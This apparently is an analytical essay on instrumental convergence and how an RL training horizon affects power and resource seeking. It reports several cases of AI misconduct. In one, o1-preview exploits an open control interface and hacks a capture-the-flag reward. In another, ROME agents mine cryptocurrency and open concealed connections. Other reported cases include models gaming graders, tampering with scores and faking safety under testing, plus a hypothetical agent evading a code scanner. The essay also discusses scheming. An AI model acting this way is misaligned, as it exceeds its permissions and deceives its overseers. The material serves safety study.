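Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER on larger maps by drawing many random reward functions and solving for the optimal policy under each. On his first map, a 3×3 grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners because it has more neighbours and is at most two steps from any cell, while each corner is four steps from the opposite one.

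He then used a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. This pattern follows from the expected maximum of n uniform draws, which is n/(n + 1). Because the agent can also stay where it is, it has four possible next cells at a junction with three exits, three in a corridor and two at a dead end, so POWER is about 0.80, 0.75 and 0.67, respectively.

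As Harris raised γ towards 0.99, the high values moved from junctions all over the maze to a few cells near its centre. He compares two junctions with the same number of exits. One is at least ten steps from the bottom right of the maze, and the other is within seven steps of every cell. With a short horizon they are equally good, but with a long one the second is better. The same thing happened on an irregular map of 220 cells. Harris concludes that as an agent's planning horizon grows, instrumental value concentrates in fewer, more central states.

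Harris's heat maps are scaled from the lowest value to the highest, so they show how the cells rank, not how much they differ. The bound of 1 − γ applies to every pair of neighbouring cells in the maze, so at γ = 0.99 neighbours can differ by at most 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by at most 0.1. At γ near 0, a dead end can have 0.13 less POWER than a junction next to it. With a long horizon, the centre is the best place to be, but a bad starting place matters less because the agent can walk to the centre. Harris also remarks that POWER always rises with the planning horizon. That is true in grids like his, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not for the state that Turner's agent can visit only every other step.

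#### Two agents in one maze

Position matters more when another agent can get in the way. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) puts two agents with unrelated reward functions in the same maze. H represents a human, and A represents a powerful AI. H learns first, and A then learns its best responses while H's policies stay fixed, on the assumption that such an AI would learn much faster than a person.

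The researchers calculated the POWER of both agents for each of the 961 combinations of positions, and then the correlation between the two. They did this at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, with and without a rule against sharing a cell. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
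| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the agents could share a cell, the longer horizon made them less opposed. Harris had tentatively suggested in his single-agent work that far-sighted agents might compete for the few states where value concentrates. On this measure, concentration alone did not increase conflict.

When a rule barred the agents from sharing a cell, the correlation was the same at both horizons, but for different reasons. At γ = 0.1, both agents lost options when they stood next to each other. In one such position, the rule lowered H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. Both were therefore better off apart, and this shared interest made them less opposed than they had been without the rule.

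At γ = 0.99, the rule made them more opposed, because A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER was highest when H was inside the corridor and A was two steps from being able to seal it. Harris explained in reply to a comment on his first post that A preferred to keep its own options open rather than stand at the mouth of the corridor. A's POWER rose because it was able to block H.

Harris and simonsdsuo noticed signs of this blocking option appearing fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they call the observation anecdotal and do not show the data. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to roughly ten steps, using the conversion 1/(1 − γ), which is about the length of a longer walk through the maze. It makes sense that a blocking position would become valuable only once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach it and benefit from it, but one maze is weak evidence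 for a general threshold.

These mazes have no deadline. The commenter on Harris's first post had also asked whether a baby would count as more powerful than an adult, since every decision in a finite life closes off some options. Harris thought it would, and suggested an experiment in which the agent enters a permanent death state after a fixed number of turns. This setup would be closer to a training episode.

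### Keeping options open and taking resources

The optimal move for most reward functions can lead to a state with lower POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example at γ = 1 in which one move leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few goals for which a state is extremely useful can raise that state's POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed separate theorems to describe what optimal agents tend to do.

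Their most general result about behaviour concerns a choice in which one branch contains a copy of the other. For example, an agent might choose between two one-way doors, one leading to a room with two shops and the other to a room that is identical except for a third shop. If a reward function makes the two-shop room the better choice, swapping the rewards of that room and its shops with those of their counterparts in the three-shop room makes the three-shop room better. Every reward function that favours the two-shop room therefore has a partner that favours the three-shop room, but some that favour the three-shop room have no partner that favours the two-shop room. In this sense, most reward functions favour the room with more options.

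The theorem holds at any discount factor γ because the swap does not depend on it, but the horizon affects the size of the majority. If the rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent stays in the shop it chooses, the three-shop room is best for half of reward functions when γ is near 0 and for three fifths when γ is near 1. However, few environments contain an exact copy of this kind, and Turner and colleagues describe the necessary symmetries as hard to satisfy.

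"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" covers many more environments at γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts. It proves that optimal policies then tend to end up in whichever part of the environment contains more possible long-run outcomes. In Pac-Man, a player who touches a ghost is stuck on a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour survival. The same argument applies to shutdown, which is also a state the agent can't leave.

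POWER changes continuously with γ, so a move that gains strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. The published paper leaves to future work whether the move is also optimal for most reward functions at those values. Turner's post, which follows an earlier version of the paper, gives a result for γ close to 1, but it assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The post applies this result to a map with the rules of noughts and crosses. At one point in the game, the only move that continues it is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each move that ends it is optimal for 10%.

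These theorems do not show that agents accumulate resources at the expense of others, as conjectured for γ near 1. Turner and colleagues call that conjecture an extrapolation from their results, and they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others. The proofs concern a single agent, and although a state could include a bank balance, they do not treat states with larger balances differently.

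An agent can gain power without others losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. He expects one agent's power to come at least partly at the expense of others' when agents want different things and won't give way. In Harris's maze, the rule against sharing a cell created this kind of rivalry, and the longer horizon made it worth exploiting.

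### From optimal policies to trained agents

An optimal policy for a given γ has a planning horizon equal to its rewarded horizon, but the two may differ in a trained agent. The theorems also average over possible goals, whereas a developer trains an agent on particular rewards.

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems, none of which depends on how long the planning horizon is. One is that avoiding shutdown differs from seeking control over people, and that Turner and colleagues connect the two "without extended argument".

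Another objection concerns how the model counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, at every discount factor. He argues that either agents could be diverted this way, which would make the danger easy to fix, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

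The same problem affects how the results vary with γ. On the candy map, a long horizon favours waiting because waiting leads to two treats and the other choice leads to one. If the other choice led instead to a shop with ten kinds of candy, a long horizon would favour the shop for ten out of every twelve reward functions.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. Most rearrangements would favour avoiding shutdown, but that is only weak evidence about an agent whose training gave it one particular set of values. For such an agent, the horizon matters because of the threshold in the candy example, where waiting became worthwhile above γ = 0.71 for one set of rewards and at no γ for another. A developer who wants to know whether longer episodes will make acquiring resources worthwhile has to find that threshold for the specific task.

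Tarsney defends a more limited version of the thesis without using a discount factor. He uses finite decision trees, in which a series of choices and chance events leads to a final outcome, and the agent cares only about that outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If a resource widens that range in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility will choose it whatever its goals are, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent will even accept some risk of a bad outcome to get the resource. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to being such resources, though he says this involves considerable idealisation.

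Time matters here because it affects which choices the agent has left. Machines that arrive after its last choice do not widen the range, and the time spent ordering them may narrow it. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs, so his strongest results rarely apply directly. Spending time to set up the server was one such trade-off.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule out one of them, leaving the rest equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that dreads a single outcome should rule it out, but an agent that wants only a single outcome should raise its chance, since ruling out another would give it a chance of only about 11%. A longer tree can contain the same choice,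 so it does not solve the problem. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. A long horizon helps only if it gives the agent such a chance.

Optimal policies also depend on knowledge that a trained agent may lack. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has five possible endings. Two of the endings each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the agent's POWER at the start is 5/6 if it knows the whole environment, 3/4 if it doesn't know how to reach those two endings, and 1/2 if it acts at random. Raising γ makes distant endings count for more but does not help the agent find them.

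In May 2023, Turner added a warning to the top of his post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning and expected it to harm readers' intuitions. He pointed to later work of his that doesn't assume optimal policies. His thesis had already extended the power-seeking results to a wide range of other decision-making procedures.

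In the theorems, the discount factor γ is part of what the agent optimises, whereas in training it only affects how much credit an action gets for later rewards. Training at γ = 0.99 therefore does not by itself make an agent plan 100 steps ahead.

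## Short maths and coding tasks: what there is to gain

In a maze, an agent's only resource is its position, but an agent built on a language model could in principle gather others, such as computing power, passwords, software and other people's answers. Whether any of them would raise its score depends on what the task already supplies and what the grader checks, and both vary between three common kinds of short task.

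| Task | What the agent could acquire | Would it raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| A maths problem without tools | Nothing outside its own text | No |
| A code repair checked by tests | Faster machines, extra software, the published fix, the hidden tests | Rarely for machines and software; often for the fix or the tests |
| A security exercise | Passwords, access to further machines, facts about the target | Yes, if they lead to the answer |

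### A maths problem without tools

A model given one maths problem and no tools can only write text. Its answer passes or fails, and nothing carries over to the next problem. None of the text runs on a computer or reaches another person, so the model has no way to rent a machine. In the formula for reinforcement pressure, the probability q of acquiring an outside resource is therefore zero, and it would stay zero even if the developer let the model write ten times as much.

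The model comes closest to investing when it proves a lemma or solves a simpler case first, then uses the result later in the same answer. This takes up space early and may save more later, so it has a break-even horizon like the server's, but the result helps with only one problem.

Adding a tool, such as a calculator program, would make an outside resource available to the model. But because the reward is capped, the program would help only with problems of medium difficulty, as the server did. Fetching it for other problems would waste effort, and on a long proof it might use up space that the model needs.

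### A code repair checked by tests

An agent that repairs software can run commands, which gives it access to more resources. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes the training of one such agent, ROME. Each task comes with a description of the problem, the source code, instructions for building the software environment, and a set of tests. The agent reads files, edits them and runs programs in a sandbox, an environment that keeps its mistakes from affecting other work. The team collected about 60,000 candidate tasks and kept roughly 2,000 of moderate difficulty. ROME earned a positive reward only when its code passed every test.

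These episodes are short. The stage of training in which agents attempt tasks can last hundreds of seconds, but most attempts finish quickly and a few run up to the model's context limit. The sandbox already contains the code and the programs needed to build it. A faster machine would run those programs sooner, but the reward does not depend on the time taken. Anything the agent installed is lost when the sandbox closes or resets.

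ROME's training also gives less credit to early moves, because it applies a discount factor, γ, to each interaction (a stretch of reasoning that usually ends in a tool call). If γ were 0.95, a download made 30 interactions before the end of a successful attempt would get about 21% of the credit given to the final step. On difficult tasks, the team started some attempts partway through a successful run, sometimes near its end, to leave the agent less to do. An agent that starts near the end has little time to benefit from a resource, even if the full repair would have left plenty.

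Information would help the agent far more than a faster machine would. The team built many tasks from problems that programmers had already solved in popular public code repositories, so an agent with open internet access might find the published fix. A copy of the tests would also help, because the agent could write code that passed them and did little else. The team's software controls each sandbox's network access, and the test files arrive only after the agent has finished. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold the resources most likely to raise the score.

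### A security exercise with a limited number of actions

In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent looks for a hidden string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (September 2024) reports tests of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on more than a hundred of these challenges. The models had a standard collection of security tools, up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and 12 attempts at each challenge. With those 12 attempts, o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the university ones and 2.5% of the professional ones.

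In a capture-the-flag exercise, a password or access to another machine can raise the score, because the flag may lie behind it. If a developer trained a model on such exercises, the training would directly reward gaining access. But gaining access would be the assigned work, much as buying stock is part of running a shop. Otherwise the exercise resembles a code repair. The organisers supply the tools, the score has a maximum, and the agent has no further use for the target once it has the flag.

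These were tests, not training, so the attempts did not change the models' weights. But the tests show how often a good score came from something other than the intended skill. OpenAI explains in a note on the professional challenges that most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen.

### Exploiting the checker

An agent seldom gains by acquiring resources in a short task, but it can gain by fooling the grader. A maths checker that compares only final answers gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct derivation, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned in training to offer an answer even when it could only guess. In software tasks, tests may miss important faults. *Let It Flow* reports that a noticeable share of the expert demonstrations its team collected passed their tests despite containing errors. The team therefore used a separate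 model to look for tasks that an agent could pass without following the instructions.

A resource lets an agent do more work in the time left, while an exploit gets the score without the work. An exploit is most valuable when time is short, because it doesn't need further time to be useful as a resource does. Suppose a repair takes five hours, and finding a way to fool the tests takes half an hour. In a one-hour episode, the agent can pass only by fooling the tests. A server that takes half an hour to set up would be nearly useless, because the repair would still be far from finished. In an eight-hour episode, the agent can pass either way, so fooling the tests no longer gives it a higher score.

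Stricter tests remove the gain from an exploit, but they can increase the gain from a resource, because the agent then has to do the work. Improving the tests therefore solves the problem of cheating when resources are plentiful, but may give the agent more reason to acquire them when they are scarce.

Training can strongly reinforce even a rare exploit. A common method samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a pass-or-fail reward, a successful attempt gets an advantage of

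√((1 − p)/p),

where p is the share of the group that passed. If one attempt out of eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6. If seven pass, each gets only 0.38. An exploit on a problem that the model can't otherwise solve may therefore get seven times as much credit as the same exploit on an easy problem. If all eight attempts fail, none gets any credit.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes, on these grounds, that hard problems should make exploitation more likely. The researchers tested whether they could predict which flaws in a grader a model will learn to exploit when the grader is a language model. Before training, they measured how often the grader wrongly accepted responses with a given pattern and how often the starting model produced that pattern. In four training runs, they blocked one pattern by rule. Their predictions, recorded in advance, correctly identified the pattern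 that came to dominate in three of the four runs, while predictions based only on the grader's error rate were wrong in all four. Four runs is a small sample, but the result agrees with the formula for reinforcement pressure, in which a large reward has little effect if the model rarely tries the behaviour.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines exploitation in four controlled environments called "vulnerability games". The researchers built a loophole into each environment and trained language models there by reinforcement learning, without telling the models to use it. In one game, a model could gain by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. In another, the score came from an automatic measure of text quality, which models could raise by copying. The self-evaluation game rewarded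 models for overstating how likely their answers were to be correct, and the tampering game let models change the field containing the score.

The models often learned to use the loopholes. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only that measure would not have noticed the problem. The habits carried over to other tasks in limited ways, and also passed from a capable "teacher" model to "student" models that learned by imitating its output. In several cases, habits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned by imitation.

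None of this requires a long episode or a stock of resources, because the environments give the models direct access to the loopholes. The study is good evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning find unintended sources of reward within short tasks. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model would first spend time getting money or computing power to earn reward later. A learned habit of changing an exposed score would be useless in an environment where the score is protected, but a habit of renting machines could still be useful there.

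Some behaviour belongs to both categories. An agent that breaks into a protected folder to read the hidden tests acquires access and information, and uses them to satisfy the checker. The break-in takes time, so it has a break-even horizon, which may be only a few minutes.

### A broken exercise in OpenAI's tests of o1

One attempt in OpenAI's security tests shows how acquiring resources can help an agent in a short task. The model was a version of o1-preview without the extra safety training that the released model received. It was supposed to attack a program on another machine, but a bug in the test system had kept that machine from starting. When the model could not connect, it explored the network and found that a control interface for the computer hosting the exercises had been left open by a configuration mistake.

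Through this interface the model found the broken machine and briefly tried to find out why it had failed. When it couldn't repair the fault, it started a new copy of the machine in a way that revealed the flag, so it didn't need to find the weakness the exercise was meant to test.

The wider access was very valuable because the model had no other way to succeed. The target was not running, so the model could not find the flag by the intended route. In the worked example, by contrast, a server only made the agent 50% faster. Here the break-even horizon was the number of actions needed to gain the access and use it, which fitted within the limit of 60 rounds.

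OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and consistent with the system administration and troubleshooting it expects of its models. It also wrote that the example reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", since the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. Both descriptions are fair, because a human technician might also look for another way into a server that had failed to start, but the model went beyond the machine that the exercise had assigned to it. OpenAI says the security of its system did not depend on the barrier that the mistake had left open.

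OpenAI reports the case under the heading "reward hacking", and it is an example of that too. The flag was meant to be evidence that the model could exploit the vulnerable program, but the way the model obtained it did not show this. If the grader had checked how the model obtained the flag, the same access would have helped only if the model had used it to repair the machine and then completed the exercise properly.

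The example comes from a single attempt in a test, so it can't show how often such models seek wider access or that training taught them to. But suppose the same attempt had occurred in training, in a group of 12 where the other 11 failed. A grader that checked only the flag would have given it full marks, and its advantage would have been about 3.3. That is one of the strongest learning signals in the batch, and it would have reinforced looking for access outside the task, all because the task was broken.

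### Diverted computing power in the training of ROME

The incident in ROME's development is harder to explain by what the agent stood to gain. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and when the researchers compared the firewall's records with the agents' records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when an agent was using tools and running code.

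*Let It Flow* reports that an agent opened a concealed connection to an outside computer, and that agents diverted graphics processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. The agents were not instructed to do either, and their tasks did not require it. The paper describes both as "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use during reinforcement learning.

Mining had no obvious benefit for the agents. It would have brought in money, but ROME's reward depended on passing tests, and money does not make faulty code pass. The agents did not have to buy anything to finish a repair, and an attempt lasting minutes would have left little time to spend the money. If the processors were useful for the task, diverting them to mining would have lowered the score.

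One possible explanation is that an agent may plan further ahead than the period its reward covers, so it could seek money that would never affect its reward. A simpler one is credit assignment. ROME's algorithm gives some credit to every interaction in a successful attempt, including detours. If an agent mined cryptocurrency and then repaired the code correctly, the update would also have made the mining slightly more likely. Training can even make a useless habit more common if the habit doesn't reduce the chance of success, as happened with Geodesic's model. Testing this explanation would require comparing the success rates of attempts with and without mining, which the report's account of the incident doesn't provide.

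*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a forum post that brought the incident to AI safety researchers' attention, claimed that the agent had decided money would help with its assigned task. Commenters pointed out that the technical report never gives this motive. "Instrumental" could mean that the agent sought money for some further purpose, or only that the behaviour arose while it was using tools. One commenter also noted that the incident appears in the report's section on preparing data, before the section on training. The agents involved may therefore have been the stronger models whose work the team collected for ROME to imitate, not ROME itself.

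According to a later statement that a commenter attributed to Alibaba, the model had been asked to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and it decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious process to find. If so, the case is less striking, because the mining was a strange way of doing the assigned work and not an attempt to get money. The same task might have come up repeatedly, which would fit the recurring alerts. But the statement is second-hand, and it does not obviously explain the concealed connection to an outside computer.

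*This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (Axios, 2026) reported that the researchers had tightened the restrictions on the model, and that neither they nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions. According to the technical report, the team also created tasks that tempted an agent into unsafe actions, such as altering protected system files to finish a job, and paired them with examples of safe solutions for later training. Training on these examples would make unsafe actions less frequent without changing what an agent could gain from them.

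If the team correctly identified the cause of the traffic, the incident is good evidence that an agent can use resources without authorisation in tasks that don't reward it. It does little to show that the reward taught an agent to gather resources.

### Why reasoning models have seemed benign

AI safety researchers disagree about what to conclude from models that learned mostly from short tasks. Some had expected that a model able to reason at length would soon begin to scheme, which means performing well in training to protect its own long-term goals. But the written reasoning of such models shows no signs of scheming in ordinary training tasks. This includes R1-Zero, an experimental counterpart of R1 that DeepSeek trained without penalising harmful thoughts in its written reasoning.

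One explanation is that reinforcement learning changed these models less than it might seem, and mostly improved their technique. A few megabytes of example transcripts are enough to make a pretrained model imitate a reasoning model, which is far less information than the model learned in pretraining. On this view, R1 was trying to solve maths problems almost from the start, and it spent nearly all of its roughly 10,000 training steps learning which methods worked. Its reasoning stayed close to how humans reason about such problems, which rarely involves plotting against the person who set them.

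A model would also have difficulty benefiting from reasoning about its training, because it lacks exact information about how the grader works and a wrong guess would lose marks. On a maths problem, a disposition to try hard earns the reward without any reasoning about who awards it. Researchers who favour this explanation expect pretraining and habits of ordinary conversation to keep influencing a model's reasoning as training grows, though they acknowledge that very different training tasks could weaken that influence.

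This argument has a gap, because a harmful disposition might take little information to specify. Its supporters estimate that a few kilobytes would be enough to make a model try hard and exploit what it already knows. They answer that the exact kind of effort matters, and that training will more easily find a personality that simply wants to solve the task. But they also expect that if a model already began its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, as much training as R1-Zero received would not remove the habit. If they are right, short tasks do little to create or eliminate scheming, and a maths model's good behaviour would be better evidence of what it was like before training than of the effects of reward.

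Critics reply that some models already reason about how to get reward, citing an experimental OpenAI model that speculated explicitly and at length about how a grader would judge it. On this account, such models still lack a coherent, long-term hidden goal because developers have not often trained them over long horizons. A model that has no use for resources later has no reason to deceive anyone to keep them.

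The other side objects that the OpenAI examples came from environments designed to pressure the model, such as tasks that rewarded breaking a rule and hiding it. The critics respond that in one of these tests the model had no assigned goal. It only came across documents saying that a high score would prevent its deployment and lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. This pressure is subtler, but the documents still made deception an obvious option. Neither side can learn much about ordinary training from such tests alone.

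The two explanations concern different parts of the formula for reinforcement pressure. Short horizons keep the gain from long-term plans near zero, and pretraining keeps the probability of trying them low. Either factor alone would produce a model like R1, so we can't tell from its good behaviour which matters more. The horizon explanation is also limited, because a model without long-term goals can still seek access that helps within the next few minutes, as the o1 case shows. A model can also seek resources for an assigned task without scheming. A better test would give copies of the same starting model equal amounts of training and change only how far ahead the rewards reach.

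### Why some short tasks still reward acquisition

An agent gains from acquiring resources in a short task only if it lacks something it needs, can get it in time, and earns a higher reward by having it. In the maths problem, the agent can't get anything outside the text, and in an ordinary code repair, it already has what it needs. ROME's cryptocurrency had no evident connection to the reward. All three conditions held in the broken security exercise.

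That combination should be rare in well-made training tasks. Suppose that 2% of tasks lack something essential, that the agent could obtain it in 5% of those cases, and that obtaining it always turns a fail into a pass. Acquisition would then decide the result of one task in 1,000, or about two tasks in a set the size of ROME's. Those two tasks could still have a disproportionate influence, because training gives extra weight to a lone success.

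Developers can keep episodes the same length and still reduce the number of tasks in which acquiring resources helps an agent. To make rewards trustworthy, ROME's team removed tasks that depended on unreliable outside services, including those that limit how often an agent can use them or block its address. In such tasks, an agent might restore its access by acquiring a second account or another address. The team also discarded attempts disrupted by temporary software failures. Both measures leave an agent with fewer chances to learn that getting around a restriction is rewarded.

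An agent is more likely to meet the same conditions in a longer task. If something it needs has a 1% chance of breaking down each hour, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 0.2% in a ten-minute task and 63% in a 100-hour task. The longer task also gives the agent more time to find a replacement and more work to use it on.

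## Two training experiments that changed the rewarded horizon

Two projects kept the task and its rewards the same and changed how far ahead training credited an action. This isolates the effect of the horizon better than comparing a maths problem, a code repair and a security exercise, which differ in much more than length. OpenAI ran its experiment with agents that played a video game, and Google DeepMind used language models and a small gridworld.

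### How OpenAI Five's horizon grew

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls a hero and collects gold and experience to make it stronger. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained over ten months by having it play against current and past versions of itself. It beat the world champions in April 2019.

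A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds, so an episode had roughly 20,000 steps. A discount factor per step is hard to interpret at that speed, and the researchers converted it into seconds of play:

H = 0.133 / (1 − γ).

This is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) multiplied by the length of a step. OpenAI Five's training began with a horizon of 60 seconds and ended with one of 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. The formula gives these weights for later rewards:

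| Horizon | γ | Weight of a reward 10 minutes later | Weight of a victory 45 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 3.6% | 0.00003% |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 19% | 0.06% |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 49% | 4% |

At first, then, an action in the opening minutes got almost no credit for winning the game. Even at the longest horizon, it got only about 4%.

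In a post about the project, OpenAI expressed the horizon as a half-life, the delay after which a reward counts for half as much (about 0.69 times H). In the training run the post describes, the half-life rose from 46 seconds to five minutes. In the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, half-lives were at most half a second. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had believed that much longer horizons would require fundamentally new methods.

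A long horizon is useful only if the learning algorithm can identify which actions led to a distant reward. OpenAI's machines sent games to the algorithm in pieces of about 34 seconds, which seldom included the final result. The network therefore also estimated how much discounted reward was still to come. If a fight or a pile of gold raised that estimate, the algorithm could credit the actions responsible without waiting for the game to end. How accurately it credited actions for their long-term consequences depended on the accuracy of the estimate.

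### What the longer horizon did to win rates

The researchers took an agent they had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several horizons, including the original one. They started with a skilled agent because they didn't expect an unskilled one to plan far ahead. The agents with longer horizons won more often against the agent they had all started from. The gains became smaller as the horizon grew, but continued up to the longest horizons tested, which were between 6 and 12 minutes.

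Berner and colleagues conclude that their algorithm could assign credit accurately over several minutes. Since the agents had the same starting point, game and rewards, the experiment is good evidence that the longer horizon improved their play. The shrinking gains are harder to interpret. They resemble the server's benefit, which also levelled off in long episodes, but a win rate can't exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink whatever the cause.

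A second training run, called Rerun, suggests that the longest horizons mattered little. The researchers started from scratch with the final version of the game and the training software. They raised the horizon from 180 to 360 seconds and planned to raise it to 840, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level before they made that second increase. It went on to win more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The researchers therefore list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out to be unimportant.

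The horizon comparison measured the agents' win rates, not how much gold they gathered. A higher win rate could have come from saving for later, better fights or better timing, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers describe how OpenAI Five's style changed over its main training run. Early on, it favored large group fights over building up resources for later, and it had no way to recover if it fell behind. With more training, it concentrated resources in its strongest heroes and went back to gathering when it was losing. The final agent still spent its resources more readily than human players, who tend to save them in case a better opportunity comes up.

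This is consistent with a longer horizon, but many other things also changed during those ten months. The agents became more skilled, and the researchers raised a setting called team spirit, which determines how much of each hero's reward the whole team shares. A hero that leaves gold for a stronger teammate loses the reward at a team spirit of 0, but loses nothing at 1, where all five heroes share every reward equally. Raising team spirit could therefore explain the concentration of resources without any change in the horizon. Berner and colleagues say that the style is difficult to analyse rigorously and that their choice of rewards probably influenced it.

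### Gold earned a reward immediately

OpenAI Five's goal was to win, but its reward also included points for things that human players generally consider good. The researchers used this technique, called reward shaping, to make credit assignment easier. A hero earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each unit of experience, and kept the points for gold even after spending or losing it. Winning the game earned each hero 5 points. Early in the game, a hero could earn the same amount by collecting about 830 gold, not counting an adjustment that subtracted the other team's average reward. Killing an enemy hero yielded so much gold and experience that the researchers deducted 0.6 points per kill to reduce the total reward.

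Training reinforced gathering gold at every horizon because the agent received points for it immediately. A longer horizon could only add credit for what the gold made possible later.

Another rule limited that addition. Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on, so they earn far more points near the end. To keep those minutes from dominating training, the researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes that had passed. This worked like extra discounting. At a horizon of 840 seconds, it reduced the value of a shaped reward ten minutes away from 49% of an immediate one to 29%.

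Suppose a hero collects 500 gold at the start of a game and gets 3 points for it immediately. The equipment it buys brings in another 500 gold ten minutes later. That later gold adds almost nothing to the payoff at a horizon of 60 seconds but about 0.9 points at 840 seconds, so in this invented case the longer horizon raises the payoff from the original gold by roughly 30%. If only the later gold earned points, the payoff would rise from almost nothing to about 0.9.

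OpenAI Five also made few investment decisions. One script chose which equipment each hero would buy and in what order, and another chose which abilities to improve. The agents learned how to get gold and how to fight with the equipment they had, but they didn't learn which equipment was worth buying.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the shaping rewards, and the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed much more practice. From watching its games, the researchers had the impression that it played less effectively early on and coordinated its fights better towards the end. Discounting could produce this pattern, since actions near the end get far more credit for a victory, but they did not test the cause.

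### Judging each step without waiting for its results

The DeepMind project cut the rewarded horizon to a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a training method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step i with

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …,

where each r is the reward at that step. MONA credits it with

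r(i) + a(i),

where a(i) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The later rewards drop out, as they would if γ were 0.

Suppose a shop agent orders stock on Monday and sells it on Friday. Ordinary training credits the order with Friday's sales. Under MONA, the order gets credit on Monday if the overseer thinks it is sensible, regardless of Friday's sales. An agent with a rewarded horizon of one step can therefore still learn to prepare for the future, as in Carlsmith's example of overseers who want long-term profit.

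The overseer can be a person, a written rule, another model, or even a team that spends weeks studying a single decision. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be, without having to work out the entire plan. This gives the agent some freedom, because people can often recognise a good move they would not have thought of.

The paper also gives a short proof that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to set up a gain for later, though it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action. The proof uses a diagram of what influences what to find paths that lead from an action, through some later event, to a reward that counts. In ordinary training, these paths run through every later state and reward, while with MONA they run only through the current step.

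In the paper's hypothetical example of unauthorised acquisition, an agent trained to make money on a computer discovers that it can send fraudulent emails and hold victims' files to ransom. A scanner that checks outgoing code catches the harmful code. If the developers train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code first, because compression leads to money later. With MONA, compressing the code would earn credit only if the overseer considered it useful in itself. The overseer wouldn't need to have anticipated this trick.

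### Early moves that pay off one step later

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks, each with only two steps. The model received the same scores under MONA and ordinary training, but ordinary training also credited the first step with the result of the second.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the problem thoroughly. The code's main score is the share of these tests that it passes. The model receives no penalty for writing very easy tests in the first step, and such tests make the second step easier.

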